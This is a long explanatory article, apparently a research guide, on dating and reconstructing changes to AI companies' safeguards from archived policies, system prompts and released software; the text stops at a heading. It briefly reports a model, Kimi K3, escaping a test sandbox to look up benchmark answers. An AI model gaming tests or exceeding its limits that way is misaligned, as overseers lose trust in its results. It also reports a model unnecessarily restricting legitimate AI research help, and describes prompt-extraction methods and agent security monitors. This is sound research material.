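# Reconstructing how AI companies' safety policies change from public software artifacts

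## Where safeguards sit and what traces they leave in public

A safeguard is any measure an AI company takes to stop its models from causing harm. It can be a way of training the model, a hidden instruction, a filter on what users send, a rule about permitted uses, or a promise to run certain tests before a release. Companies often revise their safeguards but announce only some of the changes. Researchers, journalists and customers try to reconstruct the rest from publicly available material, such as old copies of policy documents, published or leaked instructions, downloadable software, release notes and the reports that accompany new models.

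Suppose a chatbot refuses in August to help a security engineer with an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, but helps with the same request in October. The company may have loosened its rule on hacking help, but its announcements may not be enough to confirm this or date the change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes on a help page that it has been "iterating on safeguards" since it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That sentence doesn't specify when the safeguards changed or whether they became stricter or looser. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists an update to a model called chat-latest under 24 November 2026 in its *Changelog*, but doesn't describe what changed.

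A company may set its rules on hacking help in several places at once, and it can announce a change in one while quietly making another change elsewhere.

### The layers of a deployed system

Training is the lowest layer where developers can add safeguards. A model learns from a large body of text and then from reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a score. This produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Developers can teach the model to refuse certain requests or keep dangerous material out of its training data. The usual public record of this work is the model card (some companies call it a system card), a report that a company issues with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. Some companies also publish the weights, which lets anyone run the model. Companies hardly ever publish the training data or the criteria they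 use to filter it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how much can stay hidden from the public. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws rise steadily during training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to run arbitrary code on the target. The released model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained with the security material and tasks left in, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi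 model as fears grow* (2026).

An outsider almost certainly could not have discovered the cut in hacking skills from the released files. The weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, so anyone with enough hardware can measure how well the model hacks. But the obvious comparison, with the previous model, Kimi K3, is misleading. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's test. Someone who had only the two public models would have seen the score more than double and might reasonably have concluded that Moonshot had relaxed its precautions. The cut is visible only in comparison with the version trained without it, and Moonshot made the cut to avoid releasing a version that capable. The public knows about this safeguard because the company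 chose to describe it.

The system prompt, a layer above the model's weights, is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. Users normally do not see it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, call it the main way developers turn a general-purpose model into a specific product, because it sets the model's persona, permitted topics and handling of sensitive requests. They grant that developers' reasons for secrecy are partly legitimate, since the text can help attackers and expose design choices. Outsiders see a system prompt when the company publishes it or ships it inside downloadable software, or when someone extracts it from the running product and posts it. A reader must first establish that a leaked prompt is genuine.

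A company can publish only some of its system prompts. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, according to its *System prompts*. Other chats run on versions that Anthropic does not publish. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. An edit to an unpublished version leaves no public document, although users might notice a difference in the answers.

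Filters, often called classifiers, are separate programs that inspect what goes into the model and what comes out. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes automated checks that run on every request to Claude Fable 5 and block offensive hacking techniques, certain biology questions and attempts to extract the model's summarized thinking. A user can record and date the refusal that a blocked request produces, but the filter's threshold and training examples stay inside the company. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given identifier stay fixed, but it reserves the freedom to change the classifiers and other machinery around them, so the identifier doesn't show whether the filters have changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a "silent update" if the company does not publicly tie it to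 a named version and date.

Routing determines which model answers a request. For example, when a filter blocks a request to Claude Opus 5, the conversation can switch automatically to another model if the user has opted in. Anthropic charges for the substitute's answer separately, at the substitute's rates, so the trace may be a line on a bill. Whether a switch leaves any trace depends on how the company builds it.

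In Fable 5's first week, Anthropic limited the model's help with developing frontier language models without showing users when the limit affected an answer. A user who got a disappointing answer had to guess whether a safeguard had intervened or the model had done poorly. Fortune (2026) quoted Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocking the model for "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part of medical research. On 11 June, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology already did. It also apologized for making "the wrong trade-off" (WinBuzzer, 2026).

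The remaining layers are documents. Usage rules set out what customers may not do with a service. They usually cover the whole service, so a revision has no link to any particular version of a model, as Abraham and Bucknall point out. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's standing document on how it will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. Because companies publish these texts, outsiders can save them and compare them word for word. Outsiders cannot see which accounts the company suspended, which customers it exempted, or what tests its staff actually ran before a launch.

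### Names for versions and records of change

A changelog is a dated list of changes to a product, and a company may keep several. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and the tools for programmers, while separate lists cover the consumer apps and Claude Code, the company's coding tool. A reader who follows only one list can miss a change that Anthropic announced in another.

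Programmers use an identifier to tell the API which model they want. A snapshot is an identifier for one fixed version, while an alias is a convenience name that the company can point at newer versions as they appear. If the engineer with the exploit sent the requests to an alias, the August and October answers may have come from different models, and the rule may not have changed.

The form of a model name doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Under Anthropic's older scheme, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version. But claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form as that alias, is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation. OpenAI uses the term "snapshot" more loosely. In its changelog entry of 24 November, it calls chat-latest a snapshot and says the underlying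 model will change regularly. On the model's page, OpenAI explains that snapshots let customers lock in a specific version, but the only name it lists there is chat-latest.

Researchers compare two versions of a text with a diff, in which software marks every addition and deletion, line by line or word by word. Diffs are the most reliable tool in this kind of work, but also the easiest to read too much into.

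### Changes in text, behaviour and practice

One copy of Anthropic's *System prompts* page includes a statement that some chats use versions of the prompt that the company does not publish. Another copy has no such statement. A diff would show this difference, but not whether Anthropic had started running several versions of its prompt or had long done so and only then mentioned it. Neither copy is dated, so the diff doesn't even establish which text came first.

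Readers of such comparisons tend to confuse three claims that need different evidence: that a text changed, that the system now responds differently to the same request, and that the company's internal practice changed. A change in internal practice could mean, for instance, that staff now run fewer tests or apply a different standard when they approve a release.

A company's written rules, its systems' behaviour and its internal practices can each change without the others. A company might delete a sentence about malware from its system prompt because a newer model refuses such requests without it, leaving behaviour the same. It might tighten a filter overnight without editing any document. It might also stop running a test that its framework still promises, and that change may leave nothing for an outsider to find.

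| Artifact | Did the text change? | Did behaviour change? | Did internal practice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a usage policy or safety framework | Yes, conclusively | No evidence | Only that the stated promise differs |
| Two published system prompts for one product | Yes, for the published version | A reason to test, no more | No evidence |
| The same requests, sent to one product on two dates | No evidence | Yes, if the responses differ by more than chance | No evidence |
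| Downloadable weights of two models | Shows that the files differ | Yes, for the models without the company's filters | No evidence |
| Changelog entry or model card | Only if it describes an edit | The company's own account | The company's own account |

The last column contains little. Public artifacts show what a company issued, and tests show what its product did. An outsider who wants to know what happened inside the company depends on its own account or on someone with access, such as an employee or a regulator. Moonshot's removal of training data belongs in this column. Outsiders can roughly check the 81.0 per cent figure by running a similar test on the released weights, but the weights don't let them check Moonshot's account of what it removed.

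### When, what and why

Even a well-supported claim of change leaves open when it happened, what exactly changed and why, and these questions become harder in that order.

Researchers can often date a change, at least to within a range. If a policy's 3 August copy contains a sentence that its 20 August copy lacks, the company removed the sentence between those days. Small discrepancies between sources are normal. Constantin dates Moonshot's announcement to Friday 23 October and AsiaOne dates it to Saturday 24 October, probably because it was already Saturday in Beijing.

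Identifying what changed is hard because changes in different layers can produce the same symptom. If a model stops refusing a request, the cause may be new weights, a shorter system prompt, a more lenient filter or a different route. Using a fixed model snapshot narrows the possible causes. Anthropic tells customers who notice unexpected differences under a fixed identifier that the most likely cause is an update to the surrounding infrastructure, but that could still mean the router, the safety classifiers or the method of sampling the model's words.

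Occasionally a single changelog entry records what a company changed, when and why. The changelog for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* has an entry for 29 January 2026 saying that the company removed the model's default system prompt because it might confuse users and cause unexpected behaviour. An outsider could check the date and the removal against earlier copies of the files, but would have only Moonshot's word for the reason.

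With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot also explained that it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Other motives are possible. AsiaOne notes that China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before the launch, and Constantin recalls that Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August after it escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. The proposed controls are an unlikely cause unless Moonshot knew they were coming, because it must have removed the data before it finished training the model. The August episode is harder to rule out, since reports of the launch don't give a date for the removal.

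## Collecting and dating every version of a document

A researcher needs at least two dated copies of a document to show that a company changed it. These can be hard to get because companies move policies to new addresses, replace files under the same name and sometimes withdraw old versions. Starting from the wrong copy can make an edit look a year more recent than it is.

### Finding the versions

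In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered every public version of twelve AI companies' safety frameworks to measure how many changes the companies leave out of their own accounts of what changed. Before downloading anything, Zhu listed each company's versions, checking the company's framework page and version history first, then its announcement posts, and finally the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine saves copies of web pages and records when it saved them. Starting with the company makes sense because its own page shows what it counts as a version, while an archive shows only what was at an address when the archive's software visited.

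Outside groups such as The Midas Project, a non-profit, also log edits to AI companies' policies. Zhu used such trackers to find candidate versions but never relied on a tracker alone to confirm one. A tracker's staff may mislabel a file, or record the day they noticed an edit instead of the day the company made it.

Zhu also never assumed that a gap in the numbering meant a missing version. The first public version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework is numbered 1.1, and Zhu's collection has no 1.0. Version 1.0 may have been an internal draft, or Meta may never have used the number. OpenAI went from a version called "Beta" straight to version 2. Anyone who assumed that versions were missing could accuse both companies of withdrawing policies they never published.

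The evidence is better for three lost versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic confirms that they existed, because the July 2026 edition's changelog has dated entries for versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2. But by the time Zhu looked, Anthropic had removed all three texts from the portal that hosts the document. According to the changelog, version 1.1 revised the risk tiers in all four risk categories, but outsiders cannot check whether the tiers became stricter or looser without the texts.

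A company's own list of versions can also go out of date. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic stated on its index of system prompts that models from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards had one entry each. By November its page for Claude Opus 4.7 had three, dated 16 April, 30 October and 9 November. A researcher who stopped checking because of that statement would have missed two revisions. It is safer to save a dated copy of the list and keep checking the original for changes.

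### Saving each file

For each version, Zhu stored the file exactly as the company published it, along with a plain-text copy, a record of where it came from and a hash. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing even a comma changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file. The collection has 52 entries, of which 43 are frameworks and 9 are companion documents. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive. Zhu also checked nine passages that an earlier study had quoted with page numbers, and all nine matched.

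A new hash doesn't mean that anything important changed. When Microsoft replaced the first version of its framework in February 2025, for example, it fixed broken words such as "lor", which should have read "low or". A hash also doesn't show who wrote a file or when it went online. A researcher needs a record of the file's address, capture date and source for that.

Web pages need an extra step, because a new menu or footer changes the page's code even if the policy stays the same. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) extracted the main text and discarded the footers before comparing versions. The study also found that OpenAI had moved its privacy policy to a different directory of its website, and it traced the old location through the site map. Someone who looked up only the current address in the archive could have concluded that the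 policy began on the day of the move.

### Dating a change

An edit falls after the last capture of the old text and no later than the first capture of the new one.

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025. Zhu's collection includes copies from 13 February and 28 March, both labelled 2.0. Only the March copy has a page headed "Updates and changes", so DeepMind added the page in the 43 days between them. On that page, DeepMind says it corrected a link on 21 March. This date fits the interval and, if it is accurate, DeepMind added the page between 21 and 28 March. A date of 10 February would have been suspicious, because the copy from 13 February has no such page.

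More frequent captures narrow the interval. Without the copy from 13 February, the earliest possible date for the new page would be 4 February and the interval would grow to 52 days. By contrast, copies from 1 and 2 April 2025 date an edit to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to within about a day, though the edit only removed a line from the table of contents. Two identical captures do not prove that the page stayed the same between them, since a company could remove a sentence and restore it before the second capture.

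Researchers can also lose precision when they remove repeat captures from their data. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* kept only the first capture of each distinct text. That is enough for studying what the policies said, but it discards the last capture of the old text, which helps date the change. Suppose an archive captured an old policy every week from 1 March to 21 June and a new one on 28 June. A researcher with all the captures can place the change within one week, while a researcher with only the first capture of each text can only place it within 17 weeks.

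An archive can also lose text that a page loads by script, because it may save the page before the script has fetched the text. This probably explains one copy of Anthropic's index from the summer of 2026, which lists 17 models with the dates of their prompts but contains no prompt text. The word "Loading" appears sixteen times near the top. The copy is good evidence that Anthropic listed a prompt for Claude Opus 5 dated 24 July, but it provides no evidence of the prompt's wording. A researcher dating a change in wording has to rely on the captures before and after this one. With monthly captures, one empty copy can stretch the interval in which the change could have happened from one month to two.

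### Missing and faulty captures

In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) faced these problems on a much larger scale. They used the Wayback Machine to collect more than a million privacy policies from over 130,000 websites, covering more than two decades. For each website, they took one capture of the homepage from each half of every year, and their software followed the link to the privacy policy.

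Sampling twice a year limits how precisely a change can be dated, since two neighbouring captures can be almost a year apart. It was enough to show a jump in updates in the first half of 2018, when the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, but would be too coarse to show whether a company changed its policy before or after a lawsuit. If a website had no capture in the previous half-year, Amos and colleagues left its next capture out of their count of updates, because they couldn't tell when any change had happened.

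*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), a similar study of almost 5,000 websites, used homepage captures to detect when a website moved its policy. The researchers took one capture a year up to 2008, one a quarter from 2009 to 2017 and one a month after that, so they could date a move in 2005 to within about a year and a move in 2020 to within about a month.

Amos and colleagues began with 5.2 million homepage captures and obtained a document from only about a quarter of them. In 44.7 per cent of cases their software found no link to a privacy policy, and in another 7.3 per cent the homepage appeared blank. In 5.2 per cent of cases the Wayback Machine had no copy of the policy from the right half-year.

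The researchers then examined 100 random examples of each common failure by hand to see how often their software was at fault. Four of the 100 homepages on which the software had found no link did have one, as did three of the 100 "blank" pages. They estimated that the software had missed a policy in about 2 per cent of all captures. Because a missing file may only mean that the search failed, anyone who reports that a company had no policy on a given date should run a similar check.

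Faulty captures are worse than missing ones because they can look genuine. An archived page sometimes loads parts from the live website, which can put today's text inside a page from years ago. Amos and colleagues blocked all such requests. The Wayback Machine can also redirect a visitor to a capture from a different date, so they abandoned any visit that was redirected to a different half-year. They also trained a program to recognize privacy policies, and it rejected about 17 per cent of the downloaded documents because it did not classify them as policies.

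The Wayback Machine does not show which country its software visited a page from, and some websites show different text in different countries, so two captures could differ even if the company had edited nothing. The researchers had no remedy for this. The risk clearly applies to any AI company that publishes separate terms for Europe.

### Files replaced under the same name

Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with a changed version at the same address or under the same version label, so a document's text can change even when its version number does not. The dates below are the widest bounds that Zhu's copies and the publication dates allow.

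| Framework | No earlier than | No later than | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 1 November 2024 | A link added to the changelog |
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | 1 April 2025 | 2 April 2025 | A line dropped from the table of contents |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 13 February 2025 | The spelling of a contributor's surname |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 13 February 2025 | 28 March 2025 | A page of updates added |
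| Magic, version 1.0 | 2 July 2024 | 20 July 2024 | Newer benchmark scores given as the reason for a testing trigger |
| Meta, version 1.1 | 3 February 2025 | 28 March 2025 | The framework's scope and the trigger for withholding a model |
| Microsoft, version 1 | 8 February 2025 | 26 February 2025 | Broken words repaired |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Punctuation, and a passage that had appeared twice |
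| xAI, August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 22 August 2025 | "AISI" removed from a list of organizations that helped identify topics for a biological-weapons filter |

Zhu counts two of these differences as material, meaning that they change what a commitment requires. Both are in the Meta file, so none of the other eight replacements made a material change by Zhu's standard.

In the first material edit, Meta deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the framework's statement of which models it covers. Before the edit, the framework applied to models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the current frontier. Afterwards, a model that only equalled the frontier appears to fall outside it. If a company is trying to catch up with its rivals, this change could exclude the model it is about to release.

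The second edit changed the condition under which Meta would withhold a model. In the original file, Meta promised not to release a model that gave "significant uplift towards realization of a catastrophic outcome". In the replacement, the uplift has to be towards "a threat scenario". It isn't clear whether the new rule is stricter or looser. If Meta decides in advance which scenarios count, a model that opened an unforeseen route to catastrophe might no longer trigger the rule. But it may be easier to show that a model helps with a specific scenario than that it brings a catastrophe closer.

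Both files are called version 1.1, so two people could accurately quote different rules from "version 1.1". A researcher who compares the original version 1.1 with version 2, which Meta published in April 2026, may think that version 2 introduced edits Meta had made by 28 March 2025. Researchers can catch such edits by downloading the same file at regular intervals and comparing hashes, and they should cite the hash or capture date along with the version number.

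Some companies are more open about such replacements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 exists as several files with the same title and month, but the later files list the edits by date.

### Turning Anthropic's prompts into a version history

Anthropic publishes old system prompts as well as current ones, but until recently it kept them all on one long page, which made them awkward to compare. In April 2026 the software developer and blogger Simon Willison converted the page into a history that anyone can browse, which he describes in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026). The history uses Git, a program that developers use to track changes to code. Git stores a series of dated saved states, called commits. It can show the differences between any two commits and which commit last changed a given line.

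Willison had Claude Code split the page into a separate file for each model and create a commit for each prompt. He calls the commit dates "fake" because Claude Code made all the commits in April 2026 but dated each one to the day Anthropic published the prompt.

Amos and colleagues also published their collection as a Git history, but they dated each commit by when the Wayback Machine captured the text. Each date is therefore third-party evidence that the text was online at that time. Willison used the dates Anthropic gave, so if Anthropic had quietly rewritten an old entry before he copied the page, his history would show the new wording under the old date.

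Researchers can test whether a page was later rewritten by comparing it with old quotations. On 18 April, Willison quoted several passages from the Opus 4.7 prompt. Apart from a dash, they match the April entry in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the company's page for that model, as it stood in November. Anthropic therefore seems to have left those passages unchanged for at least six months. The test covers only passages that someone quoted.

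By September, Anthropic had moved the prompts to separate pages for each model. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a new version of the history that checks for changes once a day. Daily checks can date future edits to within a day if someone also records the time of each check. Willison has an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, summarize each change, partly out of concern that Claude's system prompt might influence Claude's summaries.

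The history covers only what Anthropic publishes, so a rule that disappears from it may still be in force. Claude Fable 5's published prompt included a rule that Claude could end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. Fable 5.1's published prompt omitted it. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the rule, the model described a similar procedure and attributed it to a separate block of unpublished instructions. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but it is enough to doubt that the omission means Anthropic dropped the procedure.

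### The changes between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7

In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) used the April history to compare the prompts of 5 February and 16 April 2026. Most of the safety-related edits made the instructions more cautious.

The largest change was to the section on child safety, which Anthropic greatly expanded. After Claude refuses a request for child safety reasons, "all subsequent requests in the same conversation must be approached with extreme caution". This counters the familiar tactic of rephrasing a refused request until the model accepts it.

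Anthropic also added a rule about disordered eating, which the earlier prompt did not mention by name. If a user shows signs of it, Claude should give "no specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans" on diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation, even to encourage healthier habits. Under another new instruction, Claude should not press users to stay when they want to end a conversation. A third lets it decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue or public figure. Willison connects this rule to people who force a model to answer yes or no and then circulate a screenshot.

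Anthropic also removed the 4.6 prompt's instructions to avoid describing actions between asterisks and to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly". Willison presumes that the new model no longer had these habits. Anthropic also dropped the statement that Donald Trump was the current president from the 4.7 prompt, and Willison attributes this to the new model's more recent training data.

These two prompts belong to different models, so comparing them is not quite like comparing two versions of a safety framework. The new rules Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.7 did not automatically apply to Opus 4.6, which has its own page, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), where the newest entry is from 9 November. A researcher has to follow a model's own page to find out when Anthropic changed the rules for that model.

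The next entry for Opus 4.7 after April is from 30 October. In it, Anthropic loosened the general standard for refusing by adding that "Claude defaults to helping" and declines only when there is a concrete risk of serious harm. It also tightened some specific rules, explicitly extending those on weapons to conventional arms, and added instructions on doses of medicine for children.

All three Opus 4.7 prompts ban helping with software exploits, even when the person seems to have a good reason for asking. If the security engineer who got a refusal in August and help in October had been using this model in the Claude app, the published prompt would not explain the difference.

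The October and November entries are dated ten days apart, on 30 October and 9 November. Both mention, in a list of products, the extra safety measures on Anthropic's Fable models. The October text names biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" (research on language models), while the November text names only biology and cybersecurity. The October text describes Fable 5.1 and the November text describes Fable 5.2, so the difference does not establish that Anthropic removed a safeguard between those dates. Anthropic may have released the newer model without the measure, or it may have kept the measure and left it out of the November text.

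## Reading safety instructions in released software and public code

Some AI products run partly on the customer's computer, so their makers have to ship some of the safeguards with the program. Claude Code, for example, reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, as Willison noted in September 2026. Anyone who installs the program gets much of the prompt anyway, because Claude Code assembles it on the user's machine before sending it to Anthropic's servers.

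Software releases are easier to date than web pages. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry that records a version number and a publication time for every release and normally keeps old releases available. A researcher who doubts a finding about version 1.0.0 can download that version and check it. Frequent releases also narrow the period in which a change could have been made. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Code between 29 June and 3 July 2026.

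### Open code, packaged code and posted prompts

OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, two rivals of Claude Code, are open source, meaning the companies publish the code they build the programs from. The instructions in that code have a Git history, so a researcher can find the commit that added a particular sentence. Users may receive the sentence days later, so the researcher also needs to find the first numbered release that contains it.

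Researchers can use an open history to check some company statements. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had added instructions to Codex because its new models too often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. To find out when those instructions were added, a researcher could search the history of Codex's instruction files for new wording about blocked or unfinished work, then find the first release that includes it. A match would show when the text was added, but not what effect it had. If the researcher found nothing, OpenAI might still have added the instructions on its servers.

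Claude Code also has a public GitHub repository, but it does not contain the program's source code. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, looked there for the origin of a change in one release and found only an automated commit that updated the changelog and a news feed. Researchers therefore have to take apart the released program. Anthropic compresses the code and shortens the names in it, but the sentences of the prompt stay intact because the program has to send them to the model.

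xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, posts prompts to a public repository without the software that uses them. Its staff update the repository by hand, separately from the product, so a prompt's presence there is weaker evidence than text inside a program that people are running.

### How cchistory recovers a prompt

*cchistory* (Zechner, 2025) is a tool that recovers the prompt of any version of Claude Code. It first downloads the version from npm. At startup, Claude Code compares its version number with the latest one and exits if it is out of date. To run old versions, cchistory searches the code for the error message and deletes the function that contains it. Searching for the message works better than searching for the function's name, which can change between releases.

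cchistory then runs the program with a one-word message, "hello". A companion tool, claude-trace, records the request that the program sends to Anthropic. cchistory saves the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use and any text that the program adds to the user's message. Zechner's website compares these files for any two versions and checks for new releases every 30 minutes.

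The prompt text in the code has gaps that the program fills in when it starts, so getting the finished prompt requires running the program. Every version needs a login and a live request, which can cost money, according to the tool's instructions in Pkg Stats' *@mariozechner/cchistory*. The output also leaves out any outside tools that a user has connected through MCP, a standard for such connections.

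Zechner compared versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67. Most of the edits concerned matters such as emojis and file searches, but one removed a small safeguard, an instruction for Claude to explain any non-trivial command and why it was running it, especially if the command would change the user's system. Zechner guessed that Anthropic wanted to reduce the load on its servers, but the diff contains no evidence either way.

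Some of the differences came from Zechner's own computer. Version 1.0.0 listed the contents of the working folder in its prompt, so the diff contains the name of a temporary folder that cchistory had created. That name includes a timestamp from 2 August 2025, so Zechner captured the 1.0.0 prompt long after Anthropic had released later versions. If Anthropic's servers supplied any of the text, it would be the version they were serving in August.

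A more serious weakness is that one greeting triggers only a small part of Claude Code. In ordinary sessions, Claude Code also used Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, to check whether a command hid a second, harmful one. Zechner found the instructions for this check by recording longer sessions, but cchistory's files do not include them because a greeting gives Claude no reason to run a command.

Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) instead extracts the text without running the program. By June 2026 it listed more than 500 pieces, including the instructions for the command check. The program adds many of these pieces only under certain settings, so Piebald, which makes software for AI developers, overstates when it describes them as "guaranteed to be exactly what Claude Code uses". Extraction shows that Anthropic shipped a sentence but not that a particular user's program sent it,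 which a recorded request would show.

Anthropic can also make both methods harder. On 17 April 2026, with version 2.1.113, it replaced the JavaScript program with a native binary, a file compiled for one type of computer. cchistory's way of deleting the version check relied on readable JavaScript, so it would probably need reworking for later releases. But Piebald was still extracting the prompts in June.

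### One rule on security work, from 2025 to 2026

Researchers have captured three successive wordings of Claude Code's rule on malicious code. In version 1.0.0, according to Zechner's diff, Anthropic told Claude to refuse to write or explain code that could be used maliciously, "even if the user claims it is for educational purposes". Claude also had to judge the code's purpose from file and folder names. If the code seemed malicious, Claude had to refuse even harmless requests, such as making it run faster.

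By version 1.0.67 Anthropic had replaced this with a shorter rule that began "Assist with defensive security tasks only". Claude still had to refuse to create or improve code that could be used maliciously, but Anthropic now explicitly allowed it to explain vulnerabilities and work on defensive tools. The program included the new rule twice. *Claude Code system prompt* (iainlane, 2025), a developer's posted copy that was last active on 2 July 2025, already has the new wording, so Anthropic made the change at least a month before Zechner described it.

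The third wording is in *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025), captured on 9 December 2025. It allows authorized security testing, educational work and capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. Claude may help develop exploits if there is "clear authorization context", such as a penetration test, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems. The rule also lists things to refuse, including attacks that knock services offline and attacks on many targets at once.

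Anthropic loosened the written rule each time. At first Claude had to refuse even if the user claimed an educational purpose, but later it was told to help in educational contexts. The rules also differ between products. The published Claude app prompts for Claude Opus 4.7 ban help with exploits, so the security engineer could have been refused in the app and helped in Claude Code on the same day.

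The second change is harder to date than the first. Diffchecker's *Claude Code Output Style Diff* compares captures timestamped 16 and 19 August 2025, and both have the second wording. The December capture came 112 days after the later one. The timestamps record when someone ran the program, and that copy might not have been the newest release, so the true interval could be a little wider. If the engineer had used Claude Code in August and October 2025, the new rule would be a plausible explanation, but these captures don't show whether Anthropic had introduced it by October.

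| Evidence | Version or date | Wording of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Zechner | 1.0.0 | Refuse, even for education |
| iainlane | By 2 July 2025 | Defensive tasks only |
| Zechner | 1.0.67, by 3 August 2025 | Defensive tasks only |
| Diffchecker | Run on 16 and 19 August 2025 | Defensive tasks only |
| *Claude Code System Prompt* | 9 December 2025 | Authorized testing, contests and education |
| Piebald | 2.1.114, 17 April 2026 | Same description, 98 tokens |
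| Piebald | 2.1.186, 22 June 2026 | Same description, 98 tokens |

A researcher could find the exact release that introduced the new wording by checking the releases in the interval. If Anthropic changed the rule only once in that time, the researcher can check the middle release, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. For 100 releases, this takes at most seven checks.

Piebald measures each piece of text in tokens, the word fragments that models read. The rule on malicious code had 98 tokens in both April and June 2026, so Anthropic probably didn't change it, although replacing one word with another could leave the count the same. Claude Code also includes instructions for a "security monitor", which checks what Claude does when it works unattended and blocks certain actions. Piebald's count for these instructions rose from 6,624 tokens in April to 16,651 in June, a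 change that someone tracking only the malicious code rule would have missed.

The text contains exceptions as well as prohibitions, so the extra length does not mean that the monitor became stricter. Some individual edits are easier to interpret. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) reports that Anthropic tightened the instructions for detecting attempts to smuggle data out, including instructions to trace where the data would end up.

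Piebald's lists also have to be compared with care, because Piebald expanded its coverage from 350 pieces to 515 on 12 June 2026. The June list has an instruction to get confirmation before irreversible actions and to report outcomes truthfully, but the April list has no entry under that name. Anthropic may have added the instruction in between, or it may already have been there without Piebald listing it. Searching the April package for the instruction would show which is true.

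One user's report gives a little evidence of how the first rewrite affected behaviour. Zechner had found that Claude often refused harmless work on C and C++ code, and reported that these refusals had stopped by August 2025. Anthropic may have changed other things over the same months.

*source dump of claude code*, a repost of the program's leaked source, includes a programmers' comment above the third wording of the rule. The comment forbids changes without review by the Safeguards team and asks for an evaluation and explicit approval first. Compression normally strips such comments from a release. If the copy is genuine, Anthropic had a written procedure for revising this sentence, though the comment can't show whether staff followed it.

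### Instructions that move or disappear

A deleted line may reappear somewhere else. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the last 1.x prompts with version 2.0, which Anthropic released in September 2025 alongside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, and many of its commands became milder. One deleted line told Claude never to make a Git commit unless the user explicitly asked. On its own, the deletion looks like a loosened safeguard.

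But Anthropic put almost the same sentence into a new "Git Safety Protocol". It also forbids Claude from running destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, and from overwriting the history of a project's main branch by force. The protocol is longer than the seven lines Anthropic added to the system prompt, so at least part of it must be in the tool descriptions, which gained 70 lines. A researcher who had saved only the system prompt would have seen that the old rule was gone, but not everything that replaced it.

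*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* suggests that the Git rules were responses to real accidents and that training had made some of the deleted instructions unnecessary. Both are reasonable guesses from the text. Anthropic has since given a similar reason for a much larger cut. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that the Fable 5 generation of models "want a smaller system prompt". A diff across such a cut would show many deleted prohibitions, and a researcher would have to test the model to find out which of them it still follows.

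### Changes missing from the changelog

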